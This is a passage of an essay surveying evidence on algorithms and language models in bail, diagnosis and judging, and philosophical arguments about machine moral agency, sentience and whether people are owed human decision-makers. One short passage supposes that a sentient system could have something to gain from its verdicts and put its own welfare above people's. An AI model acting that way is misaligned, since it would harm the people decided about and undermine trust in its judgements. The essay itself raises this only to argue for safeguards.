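D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. He could check the algorithm's refusals against the repayment records of borrowers whom loan officers had approved, but he couldn't check its approvals of people the officers had refused, because they had no repayment records.

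An analyst can safely assume that people who were refused would have behaved like approved people with the same records only if the officers noticed nothing relevant beyond those records. A judge may release one defendant and detain another with an identical file because the second threatened a witness in the corridor. An analyst with only the files would conclude that the judge had been inconsistent, and would credit the algorithm for releasing the second defendant, who was dangerous.

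Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a way around part of this problem. They had records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained a machine-learning model to predict who would fail to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. Their method relies on some judges being more lenient than others and on cases reaching judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record, and have the algorithm choose the 10 with the highest predicted risk to detain. The algorithm and the strict judge have then each released 80 out of 100 similar people, and the researchers can count how many in each group missed court without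 guessing any outcomes.

In the paper's simulations of a citywide policy, the algorithm did better than the judges. Choosing whom to detain by predicted risk cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no rise in failures to appear. The simulations fill in missing outcomes from defendants with similar records, so these figures are less reliable than the comparison between lenient and strict judges, which also favoured the algorithm.

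Some of the judges' errors involved the riskiest defendants. They released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released then failed to appear. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions also outperformed them, much as Dawes's models of individual people had, which again suggests that noise caused some of their errors.

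The comparison between judges can test what happens when an algorithm detains more people than a lenient judge, but not what happens when it releases people whom lenient judges detained. It also assumes that lenient judges are about as good as strict ones at telling defendants apart. The algorithm didn't affect whether any real defendant was released or jailed, so the study can't show what judges would have done if they had seen its predictions.

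### A randomised trial of a bail score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there either releases the person on a signature, with no deposit, or requires cash bail. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and nine facts about criminal history to estimate three risks: that the person will miss court, commit a new crime, or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns these risks into a recommendation. For each case, chance determined whether the judge saw the assessment. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests.

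The researchers counted a decision as wrong if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have committed no new crime after release on a signature, or released someone who did commit one. Wrongful demands for cash bail can't be observed, for the same reason that D'Amour's missing loans couldn't. But random assignment lets the researchers measure how the number of these errors differs when the judge sees the score. Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants would commit no new crime if released on a signature. Because the cases were split at random, this number should be about the same with and without the score. If the judge releases 60 of those 75 without the score and 58 with it, the score has produced two more unnecessary demands for bail per 100 defendants. The difference would still be two if the unknown number were 80 instead of 75.

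In the trial, judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but their error rate did not change significantly, either overall or for any of the sex and race groups examined. The estimates were fairly precise, so the trial would probably have detected a large improvement.

Testing the algorithm alone was harder, because it never decided a case. The difficult cases are those in which it recommended release and the judge required bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the result as if all of these defendants would have offended and again as if none would have, which gives a range that must contain the truth. Its width is

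(1 + *l*) × share of cases in which the algorithm would release and the judge required bail

where *l* is how bad an unnecessary demand for bail is, compared with a release that leads to a new crime. The closer the judge and the algorithm are to agreement on such cases, the narrower the range.

Even with that uncertainty, the score alone would have required cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did, without preventing significantly more crime. Its overall error rate for non-white defendants was also higher than the judge's. The judge performed better whenever an unnecessary demand for bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios the data did not show which was better, and they did not favour the score at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The researchers also gave the score's inputs to Llama3, an open language model from 2024,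 and asked it to choose between bail and release. It also chose bail too often.

Ben-Michael and colleagues present these results as an illustration of their method, not as final findings. They used interim data from about 40 percent of the cases enrolled in the trial, all from one county. Llama3 is an old model, and it received only the few facts used to calculate the score, whereas the judge saw the defendant in person.

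The New York and Wisconsin studies tested different things, so their results are less contradictory than they look. Kleinberg and colleagues compared a model trained on a very large number of local cases with judges *at the same rate of detention*, so the algorithm could do better only by ranking defendants more accurately. The Wisconsin trial also tested the formula's cutoff, and the formula recommended cash bail more readily than the judge thought necessary. A score that ranks people reasonably well can still lead to worse decisions than a person would make if its developer sets the cutoff in the wrong place. The outcomes were also different, with missed court dates in New York and new crimes in Wisconsin. The Wisconsin trial is the better guide to what its tool did in a courtroom, but the New York study is better evidence that judges rank risk badly enough for a good model to improve on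 them.

Dyevre (2026) surveys the field in *Man and Machine* and concludes that algorithmic aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The algorithms could still be accurate, because an accurate prediction doesn't change a decision if the judge ignores it.

### Current language models against doctors

Most of the studies above tested formulas with a few inputs. Language models can read the whole file, and they have mostly outperformed professionals in recent comparisons.

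A study published in *Science* in April 2026 tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1 on real emergency-department records. The model worked from written documentation alone (Smithsonian Magazine, *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients*). Its diagnosis was correct or close to correct in 67 percent of cases, against 55 percent for physicians (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026). The comparison was with two experienced physicians, and the model had only the limited information available at the time (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). Two physicians are a small sample, especially since physicians' judgements vary. However, OpenAI released that preview in 2024, so current models can probably do better with the same records.

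*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared newer systems with physicians on 150 primary-care cases. It scored choices of tests and initial treatment from 0 to 100, and recorded how often each was rated poor or very poor. In the table, Doctorina is a specialised clinical system, and the other systems are general models.

| | Tests to order | Initial treatment | Poor or very poor verdicts |
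|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 90.3 | 86.6 | 4.7% |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 | 5.3% |
| Kimi | 86.4 | 82.4 | 5.3% |
| GPT | 80.5 | 73.2 | 6.7% |
| Gemini | 72.1 | 62.9 | 14.0% |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 | 20.7% |

The researchers call this scoring scale exploratory, so the gaps between scores matter more than the exact values. The best model outscored the worst by nearly as much as it outscored the physicians. On initial treatment, Gemini was less than two points ahead of the physicians. Even if a hospital has read that "AI outperforms doctors", it still needs to find out whether that is true of the model it plans to buy.

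Models may have the largest advantage on the diseases doctors have the least experience with. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested a system that combines a medical language model with searches of the scientific literature. They compared it with physicians ranging from residents to senior specialists. The physicians' accuracy fell as diseases became rarer, but the system's did not. A doctor may see a rare disease once in a career or never, while the system can look up published cases. This is fairly good evidence that different cases are hard for people and for systems.

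### Current language models against judges

In law, the most direct evidence comes from experiments that researchers ran first on judges and later on a model. In one, 31 American federal judges decided a simulated war-crimes appeal. The researchers varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed remorseful or contemptuous, an attitude that was legally irrelevant. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-4o. The model followed precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic, whereas the judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave precedent less weight.

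Critics of that study said a war-crimes appeal is far from a judge's normal work, so *Silicon Formalism* used a car accident. A passenger sues the friend who was driving, and her damages for pain and suffering come to $750,000. Kansas law would cap these damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. The judge must choose which state's law to apply. In half of the cases the court sits in Wyoming, which has a clear rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. In the other half it sits in South Dakota, which has a vaguer standard that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case applies. *Silicon Formalism* takes that to be the state where both friends live.

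The 61 federal judges followed the law in 52 percent of cases, about the same as if they had chosen at random between Kansas and Nebraska. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed it in 100 percent. Some older models without step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse than the judges. Sympathy had no effect on the judges or GPT-5 this time.

Posner and Saran warn against reading the 48 percent as pure error. A standard like South Dakota's gives judges discretion, and some may have used it to reach a result they thought fairer. Legal realists, who hold that judges depart from formal law for moral and practical reasons, would add that such departures help the law to develop and keep public support. If they are right, a judge who never departs from formal law is worse in one respect. In *Judge AI*, the model behaved most like law students, whom few people would want as judges. This defence of the judges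 is weaker for Wyoming, where the rule leaves little to interpret. It also doesn't explain why judges with the same papers would reach opposite results, which is hard on the parties whatever the reason.

The experiment also left out much of what trial judges do, because another judge had already found the facts and the file contained every legal source the parties had cited.

### Whether the lead depends on checkable answers

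*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. A plausible explanation is that it is much easier to reward a model for good output in training when a program can verify the output than when success is a matter of opinion. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes supporting results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

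Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that being worse at something is different from improving at it slowly. He estimates that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify, and argues that they are improving quickly there too. Both sides could be right about the present. A deployer choosing a system this year should care more about its current performance than its rate of improvement.

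Kapoor and colleagues were writing about AI research, and the pattern is less clear in medicine and law. A diagnosis is easier to check than a treatment plan, since later tests often confirm or refute it, so if the hypothesis applied to medicine, models should have a bigger lead in diagnosis. But o1 led by 12 percentage points on emergency diagnoses, while the best model in the primary-care study led by about 25 points on initial treatment. The two studies used different models, doctors and scales, so the comparison doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it doesn't support it either.

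Bail also fits the hypothesis poorly, but for a different reason. It is very easy to check whether a released defendant is arrested again, yet the algorithms still did worse than the judge in Wisconsin. An outcome that is easy to check afterwards can still be hard to predict, particularly from ten facts. Contract disputes and mathematical proofs are different because the text usually contains everything needed for the answer.

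Treatment plans fall under what Moor calls fuzzy standards, so the evidence on them is hard to interpret. Researchers have to ask experts which plan is better, and the experts' judgements are inconsistent and may be swayed by length or polish, which language models produce easily. A model's large lead on treatment plans could therefore mean that it treats patients better, or it could partly reflect a writing style that graders like. Hiding which plans came from the model removes one source of favouritism, but researchers would have to follow the patients to find out which plans helped them more.

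## Whether a system that feels nothing can judge

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make important decisions about people, however accurate they became. Moor quotes his view that a computer doing the work of a judge or psychiatrist might sometimes reach the correct decision, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". His objection is to how the computer reaches its verdict, so evidence that models diagnose better than doctors would not answer it. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, Weizenbaum thought deciding was a form of computation that someone could program, whereas choosing came from judgement, which can take account of emotion and other non-mathematical factors.

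Two hospital decisions help to test this view and its rivals: whether a shadow on a chest scan is a tumour, and whether to end life support for an unconscious patient who left no instructions. The tumour question has a right answer, which a biopsy can usually confirm. The life-support decision depends partly on predicting how likely the patient is to wake up, but also on what the patient would have wanted and how much suffering a small chance of recovery is worth.

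Weizenbaum argued that computers should not make some decisions because they are outsiders to human affairs, as a traveller may be to another culture. Moor replies that this confuses lack of information with lack of competence. A visiting physician may treat an illness better than any local, and a computer may be very good at making decisions about bacterial infections even though it never has one. Moor accepts that there may be good reasons not to let outsiders make some decisions. But he thinks that how well an informed outsider would decide is an empirical question, and that Weizenbaum tried to answer it without evidence.

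Moor also points out that Weizenbaum never says what he means by "bases". If he means the computer's internal workings, these will very likely differ from a person's in any computer that outperforms people, but Moor cares only whether they reliably produce good decisions. If he means the justifications a computer could offer, some might be excellent. Moor imagines a computer that gives a judge detailed precedents or even a superb theory of justice.

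Moor is convincing about the scan, since most radiologists have never had lung cancer and patients don't mind. He is less convincing about life support. Someone could tell the computer about the patient's religion, prognosis and past remarks, but more information may not help if the computer has no idea what suffering is like. Moor's reply works only if people can pass on everything the decision requires as information, and neither he nor Weizenbaum showed whether they can.

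### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued that computers are capable of *reckoning*, or calculation, but lack *judgement*, which he defined as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a friend of Smith's, explains in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that "dispassionate" here means fair and open-minded, and that Smith thought good judgement required caring about the world. She counts even very impressive feats, such as winning gold medals in mathematics competitions and conversing fluently, as reckoning.

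A system that only reckons works on representations, such as a patient's file, with no commitment to whether the world is as the file describes. Smith thought that judging requires being able to tell appearance from reality and caring about the difference. He wrote that computers "don't give a damn", since nothing matters to them, although the ways they represent the world matter to their users.

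Suppose a technician files one patient's scan under another patient's name. A careful radiologist may notice that the ribs look too young for an 80-year-old man and phone the ward. A system that only classifies shadows will miss the error. But a developer could add a check for mismatched scans, and a language model with access to both the scan and the notes might spot the problem without one. For this kind of task, caring seems useful mainly because it makes people check things, which a system might do without caring.

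Caring is harder to replace with a list of checks when the decision is about life support. The patient's notes may include a remark that he "never wanted to be a burden", and somebody has to work out whether he meant it or was being polite. A doctor committed to finding out will ask the family, and perhaps ask again if the answer sounds too convenient. A model could recommend the same questions. On Smith's view, it still wouldn't care whether the answers were true, but the patient might be no worse off for that.

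Mitchell thinks that Smith's criticism still holds for language models. They learn from text in which people have already divided the world into objects and made sense of it, and she argues that they can't reliably deal with whatever their training left out. This is a claim about performance, so better models could prove it wrong. Smith's claim that nothing matters to a computer should be considered separately, partly because no test score could disprove it.

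Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning where a situation required judgement, and that they would be so impressed by reckoning that they came to expect human thought to resemble it. The first fear is hard to act on because he gave no test for which situations require judgement. He also described judgement as a standard that human thinking should aspire to, so he did not suppose that people always meet it. A radiologist on the eightieth scan of the day, for example, may be reckoning too. A hospital should find out how often its doctors have the time and information to exercise judgement before it reserves a decision for them on the ground that judgement is needed.

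### The moral zombie argument

Smith's idea of caring leaves unclear whether a system would have to feel anything to care. The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that it would. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz imagines *moral zombies*, which help and hurt others as people do but never feel pain, sympathy or guilt. She regards algorithms as partial, real versions of these zombies, because they affect who gets hired or jailed and feel nothing about it. She asks whether such a creature could be a *moral agent*, meaning someone who can act for moral reasons and answer for what they do.

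Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, one must have felt pain.
2. Without feelings and the understanding they bring, nothing can have value for a creature.
3. A creature that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
4. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
5. Therefore a creature that feels nothing cannot be a moral agent.

Véliz's example is a robot that carries a person's heavy shopping. She argues that the person's aching arms only trigger an instruction and give the robot no reason to help, since it has no wish to relieve them and no idea what aching is like. The robot's so-called values are at most items on a list with a number beside each. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without some feeling.

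Véliz doesn't require experience of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. She also doesn't think that sentience is enough. Her example is psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and able to report what other people consider wrong, but who lack guilt and sympathy. She agrees with philosophers who deny that psychopaths are full moral agents, and concludes that intelligence alone doesn't produce moral agency. Her conclusion is reasonable, but psychopaths do have experiences, so their case is better evidence that moral emotions matter than that sentience does. Véliz answers that moral emotions depend on sentience, and cites research in which the more callous psychopaths also tolerated more pain. The research fits her view, but a correlation can't show that feeling less pain makes people callous.

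Véliz's claim about understanding is open to question. A system might know what causes pain, how badly people want to avoid it and that it is wrong to inflict it for fun, without knowing what pain is like. Véliz would say that such knowledge can't make the system value anything, but this depends on Hume being right, and Immanuel Kant thought that reason alone could move people to do their duty. Philosophers sometimes imagine a Vulcan, a conscious being who reasons carefully but never feels anything good or bad. If a Vulcan doctor stopped treatment because she had concluded that continuing would wrong the patient, it would be odd to say that she had no moral reason for stopping. This example is a problem for the idea that moral agents must have feelings, but because the Vulcan is conscious, it doesn't show that something with no inner life at all could be a moral agent.

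Véliz also wrote that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it. Today anyone can type an argument into a language model and get a different recommendation. Véliz could consistently reply that the model still doesn't feel the force of the argument, but then a system's behaviour might not show whether it was persuaded or programmed.

Véliz's argument has little bearing on the scan, since identifying a tumour doesn't require knowing what cancer feels like. Whoever sets the system's threshold answers the moral question of how many needless biopsies are worth accepting for each tumour found. Life support is more difficult. Véliz expects a system to pursue proxies for moral reasons and to go wrong where the two conflict, as a robot told never to make people cry would if it refused to vaccinate children. Similarly, a system trained to avoid complaints from relatives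 might recommend continuing treatment against the patient's wishes.

Doctors depend on proxies too. They can't feel a patient's pain and have to go by grimaces and heart rate. They can also imagine being in the patient's place, and their own experience of pain may well help them do this. But imagining can also mislead them. A healthy doctor may dread living with paralysis more than people who live with it do.

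### Morality without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders argue that a moral agent needs no feelings, free will or other mental states, a view they call "mind-less morality". They define an agent as something that responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent counts as a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil.

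Floridi and Sanders ask the reader to imagine watching two carers, H and W, through a security camera. Both respond to patients, act on their own initiative and learn from earlier treatments. H kills a patient and W cures one. One is human and the other is artificial, but an observer who sees only their behaviour can't tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents. They agree that it would be ridiculous to blame software, but they distinguish being the source of good or evil from deserving praise or blame for it. A rescue dog that finds a missing person has done something good, even if it was only playing a game.

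Véliz rejects the distinction between moral agency and responsibility, because she thinks we already treat someone as responsible when we identify them as a moral agent. Much of this disagreement is about how to use the term "moral agent". A hospital could accept that software is a source of good and evil without believing that it understands either.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* raises a more practical objection, starting from Floridi and Sanders's own point that whether something counts as an agent depends on which of its features an observer considers. A user may see only the system's behaviour, but a designer can see what produces it. If a table that the system can't modify controls that behaviour, the paper argues, then the system is not a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. This clearly covers Kentucky's bail table. It also seems to cover a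 scan reader whose weights stay fixed after training, since it can't change its own rules either.

Floridi and Sanders propose that an agent is morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold. A hospital could set a similar threshold for the scan, calling a system acceptable if it missed no more than 2 percent of tumours and recommended no more than a set number of needless biopsies. For life support, someone would have to specify in advance how much suffering each chance of recovery justifies, and for which patients. Floridi and Sanders leave it to people to set such limits using their ethical judgement. Their theory can therefore help determine whether a system has met a standard, but most of the difficulty in the life-support decision is in choosing the standard.

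Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, require more of an agent than Floridi and Sanders do. They argue that current AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium, which moves towards food to survive, whereas AI systems get their goals from developers. They also compare AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, whose values were imposed by others. This comparison doesn't entirely help their case, because people raised that way are usually still moral agents. Formosa and colleagues would presumably reply that such people can come to question their values and current AI systems can't.

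Even so, they don't rule out that a future system could have limited moral agency without consciousness. They rely on a later classification of Moor's. Formosa and Ryan illustrate it with everyday machines in *Making Moral Machines*. A kettle that can burn someone's hand merely has ethical effects. A cash machine that always dispenses the right amount behaves honestly because of how its designers built it, but it doesn't represent honesty. An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical principles and uses them to decide what to do. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Formosa and Ryan think developers could probably already build a crude explicit agent, such as a car that, when it can't avoid a crash, swerves towards the lane with fewer pedestrians because it has a rule to maximise happiness.

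That car is very different from a doctor at a bedside. Formosa and colleagues have in mind a system that could identify the moral considerations in many unfamiliar situations and weigh competing principles. They concede that it might only appear to deliberate, and say that they are exploring the implications of moral agency without consciousness, not arguing for it. Véliz thinks no such agent can exist, because identifying ethical problems and responding to them adequately requires sentience.

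Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a system could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and even understand morality without being conscious. If so, moral understanding does not require experience, and Véliz's argument fails at its first step. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) makes the weaker claim that forming rules, checking them for consistency and generalising from principles count as moral reasoning even without experience, but leaves open whether full moral agency requires consciousness. Such reasoning may be all that a hospital needs. A system that detected when a doctor had given opposite advice about two very similar patients would be useful whether or not it was a moral agent.

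### Getting the decision right

The patient on life support has an interest in the right decision, whether a person or a system makes it. Just as a smoke alarm detects danger without being afraid of fire, a system might *track* moral reasons without feeling anything. Its recommendations would change when morally relevant facts change and stay the same when only irrelevant facts do. A hospital could test this by editing patients' files. The recommendation should often change if the patient's known wishes change, but not if only the patient's race or the relatives' politeness does. Passing would show that the system tracks these reasons in cases like the ones tested, though Véliz's worry about unfamiliar cases would remain.

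People can fail such a test because they have feelings. Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges in the simulated war-crimes appeal, but not GPT-4o. A doctor who is fond of a patient's family might continue treatment to put off a painful conversation with them. Feelings can also help, as when sympathy leads a doctor to notice that a patient who says she is fine is terrified.

Véliz describes sentience as the basis of an inner laboratory, in which people imagine what an action would do to somebody and flinch or smile at the thought. If this lets people handle new situations well after seeing few similar ones, systems without sentience might do worse on unusual cases or need far more examples. The hypothesis is sensible, but her argument about moral agency doesn't establish it. Testing it would require comparing doctors' and models' answers on unusual end-of-life cases, and someone would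 first have to decide which answers were good, as with treatment plans.

Moral agency matters more when something goes wrong. If a system isn't a moral agent, people have to answer for its decisions, however accurate it is. But this is no reason to expect the system to make more mistakes than they would.

### How safe it is to assume that a system feels nothing

The assumption that a system feels nothing is about as safe for a scoring formula as any assumption about minds can be. Kentucky's bail table, for example, is simple enough that a clerk could work through it with a pencil. Véliz admits that she can't prove an algorithm feels nothing, but says she can't prove that a rock feels nothing either.

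Language models are a harder case. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) used a range of leading theories of consciousness to assess different systems. They found that the evidence was against 2024 language models being conscious, but that it was not decisive and was much weaker than the evidence against simpler AI systems. This result depends on which theories they included and how they weighed them, and today's language models are considerably more capable.

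Philosophers disagree about whether AI could ever be conscious. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites a 2020 survey in which about 50 percent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems, and about 22 percent rejected it or leaned against it. These figures don't show that half of them would call a current chatbot conscious. On biological views, no AI system can be conscious, whatever it does. Véliz has some sympathy with these views and suggests that feeling may require a body like ours, with a heart that beats faster in excitement.

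A system could be conscious without being sentient. It might see colours, for example, without anything feeling good or bad to it. The assumption that language models aren't sentient is therefore at least as safe as the assumption that they aren't conscious. Because researchers disagree deeply about how to test AI for consciousness, *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) proposes checking whether a system has states that would feel good or bad *if* it were conscious. If researchers could establish that a model had no such states, they would have good grounds to call it insentient without settling whether it was conscious. Asking the model whether it has feelings is much less useful, because it learned from text by people who do have feelings and could write "that upsets me" whether or not anything upset it.

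The assumption that current language models feel nothing is probably reasonable, but a hospital shouldn't base an important policy on it. If it turned out to be false, Véliz's argument would no longer rule out moral agency for these models, though they still might not have it, since she thinks moral agents may need guilt and compassion as well as sentience. Smith's objection would be weakened less, because a dog can feel pain and care about its dinner but can't deliberate about a bail application, and a language model could similarly have feelings without caring whether what it wrote was true.

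Weizenbaum's objection might be unaffected if machines had feelings, because a machine that enjoyed things no person could understand would still be an outsider. Moor's reply would also stand, since he judges competence by results and justifications. Semler, like Floridi and Sanders, argues that moral agency doesn't depend on consciousness, so their arguments apply whether or not machines feel anything. *Artificial Persons* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI systems could in principle be persons whether or not they are sentient.

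Sentience could even make a system a worse judge, because the system might have something to gain or lose from its verdicts. Moor wanted to stop computers from ever deciding to promote their own welfare at the expense of people's. Judges with a personal stake in a case are supposed to stand aside, and a hospital that used a sentient system might need a similar rule.

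## Whether people are owed a decision by a person

Suppose a court lets software sentence a man for robbery. The software gives him four years, and every experienced judge who reads his file agrees. He can't complain that the sentence was inaccurate, biased or a matter of luck. Some philosophers think the court has still wronged him, because no person made the decision. If they are right, better software would not remove that wrong.

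### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that judges and doctors owe *recognition respect* to the people they decide about. She takes the term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. It means the respect people are entitled to simply as human moral agents, whether or not they have done anything admirable.

In Susienka's view, recognition respect requires someone to bear the moral weight of the decision. A judge who sentences a particular man to four years in prison does this by endorsing the sentence, knowing what it will mean for his life, and taking responsibility for it even if it is correct. An official who only reads out the software's verdict does not bear that weight. Susienka thinks people ought to feel something when they make a life-changing decision about somebody.

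Her argument is about relationships that already carry duties, such as those between doctor and patient, judge and defendant, or fellow citizens. She sets aside self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which often have to act too quickly for a person to take over. She also answers the objection that a court with only software judges would treat everyone equally. She says people in such a court would all be treated the same way, but without a judge who recognised them as equals.

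Susienka also objects that a system gives the defendant only "a report about people like me". She goes too far in claiming that probability tells us nothing about an individual case. A patient considering surgery has good reason to ask how often it works, and doctors and judges also learn from similar cases. The objection is stronger when a system misses something that sets a person apart, but then the decision is likely to be less accurate, and her argument was supposed to hold even for accurate decisions.

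Susienka thinks delegating decisions diminishes the decision-maker too. Judges who sentence people see what a law does to them, and may come to question whether it is right. Software that correctly applied the US Fugitive Slave Act would have sent people back into slavery without any judge facing them. Following the philosopher John Dewey, she adds that democracy suffers when citizens stop feeling responsible for their society. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how people will change, and she supports it more with argument than with evidence.

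Officials often bear no moral weight either. The Australian tax officer who wrote to Joseph Pintarich did not read the letter before sending it. A judge with forty bail hearings before lunch may not give each defendant much thought. Susienka could answer that these officials neglect a duty, whereas software cannot have one. That difference is real, but the defendant gets no more respect from the hurried judge than from the software. Keeping people in charge achieves what she wants only if they have the time and authority to take each case seriously. She doubts that people assigned to check a system would often override it, so she would not be satisfied with a person who merely approves its decisions.

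Her argument is compatible with software that gives advice, since a judge who studies a recommendation and agrees with it has endorsed it. But judges can endorse a recommendation only if they are free to reject it, and they will sometimes reject accurate ones. Showing people this respect doesn't change the outcome in the robbery case, because the judge would have agreed with the software, but in other cases it may mean that somebody gets the wrong decision.

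### Being harmed and being wronged

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines an executive, Camilla, who must dismiss one of two employees but has no time to choose between them. She can leave the choice to her assistant manager or to an AI system, and either would choose correctly and give good reasons. Semler argues that Camilla does something wrong if she uses the system, because current AI systems are not moral agents and she would be replacing what should be a moral action with mere behaviour.

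The difference is clearer if Fabiana, the employee who loses her job, believes the choice was a mistake. Losing it harms her seriously whether the assistant manager or a system made the choice. If the assistant manager treated her unfairly, he also *wronged* her, and she can demand an apology, compensation or an admission of fault. A system that is not a moral agent cannot wrong her, just as the wind cannot.

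Semler argues that a decision-maker that can't violate Fabiana's right to a fair decision can't respect it either, which would make the right trivial. Semler is answering the objection that it might be better to be harmed without also being wronged. There may be nobody to complain about when a firm goes bankrupt and everyone loses their job, but Camilla's firm is choosing whom to dismiss.

Fabiana could still say that Camilla wronged her. Semler replies that this misidentifies the wrong, because Fabiana's complaint is about being dismissed by mistake, and Camilla's only fault was using the system. But Camilla dismissed Fabiana, whatever method she used to choose her, just as a builder with a faulty spirit level still built the crooked wall. An employer who owes staff a fair decision can fail in that duty by relying on a system that makes an unfair one.

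Semler allows some exceptions. She thinks it may be fine to delegate low-stakes decisions, and that people can waive their chance to be wronged. She also accepts the philosopher John Danaher's suggestion that it might sometimes be better to let a machine make a tragic choice, where every option would leave a person feeling they had done wrong. Susienka would probably disagree, since she most wants somebody to bear the weight of those choices.

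### Moral agents who feel nothing

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that there would be reason to prefer a human decision-maker even if AI systems were moral agents, able to understand moral reasons and act on them, but not conscious. This preference might seem mere prejudice. Semler calls the view that there would be no reason for it *Indifference*, and rejects that view because of two asymmetries.

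The *moral status asymmetry* is that people can be wronged and these systems could not. An artificial judge could violate a defendant's rights but would have no rights of its own. The *affective asymmetry* is that people feel emotions, while these systems would have at most something that works like them. An artificial judge could take into account that a prison sentence would devastate a family without feeling anything about it.

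Semler argues that these asymmetries matter when a decision depends on a relationship, or when people want the decision-maker to feel the consequences. She compares artificial agents to a company that has spilled oil. The company can pay compensation and change its safety procedures, but the public may also want someone to feel bad about it.

She thinks a mechanic deciding whose car to repair first could just as well be an artificial moral agent, because customers need only competent work and fair consideration of their claims. A military commander who sends a soldier on a mission that may be fatal should be human, partly because soldiers need to trust one another and share the danger. Jurors should be human because they are supposed to be the defendant's peers, and an artificial juror could never be in the defendant's position. Whether a doctor should be human depends on the situation, since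 a patient may want a relationship with a doctor over years of treatment but not need one for a single screening.

The first asymmetry depends on Semler's assumption that only conscious beings can be wronged, which some philosophers reject. An objection to the second is that the person affected often cannot see the decision-maker's feelings. Surgeons may learn to stay detached while they operate, and few patients would feel disrespected by that. Semler's conclusion is also more modest than Susienka's, since it says only that there is sometimes a reason to prefer a human decision-maker and leaves open whether anyone has a right to one.

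### How automation changes what is being decided

We can more easily suppose that software is right about some decisions than about others. Solove and Matsumi point out that whether someone committed a crime has a correct answer, but how long they should spend in prison may not. The length of a sentence depends partly on what punishment is for. Software can estimate the probability that an offender will commit another crime, but a court still has to decide how much that probability should count.

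One worry is that courts will give too much weight to whatever a system can calculate. Suppose one burglar stole to pay for drugs and has a 60 percent chance of reoffending, while another spent weeks planning to rob an elderly neighbour and has a 20 percent chance. A judge who thought mainly about what each deserved might give the second burglar the longer sentence. If each file opens with the percentage, the judge may think mainly about risk instead. Even if both percentages were accurate, the purpose of the sentence would then have changed without anyone deciding to change it.

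The risk also depends on the sentence. Training in prison may lower it, and time spent with other offenders may raise it, so a court would be wrong to treat the percentage as a fixed fact about the burglar. Solove and Matsumi see a similar problem in law-school admissions. A system that looks for applicants who will pass the bar exam and earn well could reject someone who would have become a good but poorly paid public-interest lawyer.

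They even find some merit in inconsistency, which Sunstein counts against human judgement. Disagreement among officials may reflect real disagreement in society, though that doesn't help a person whose case went to the harsher official.

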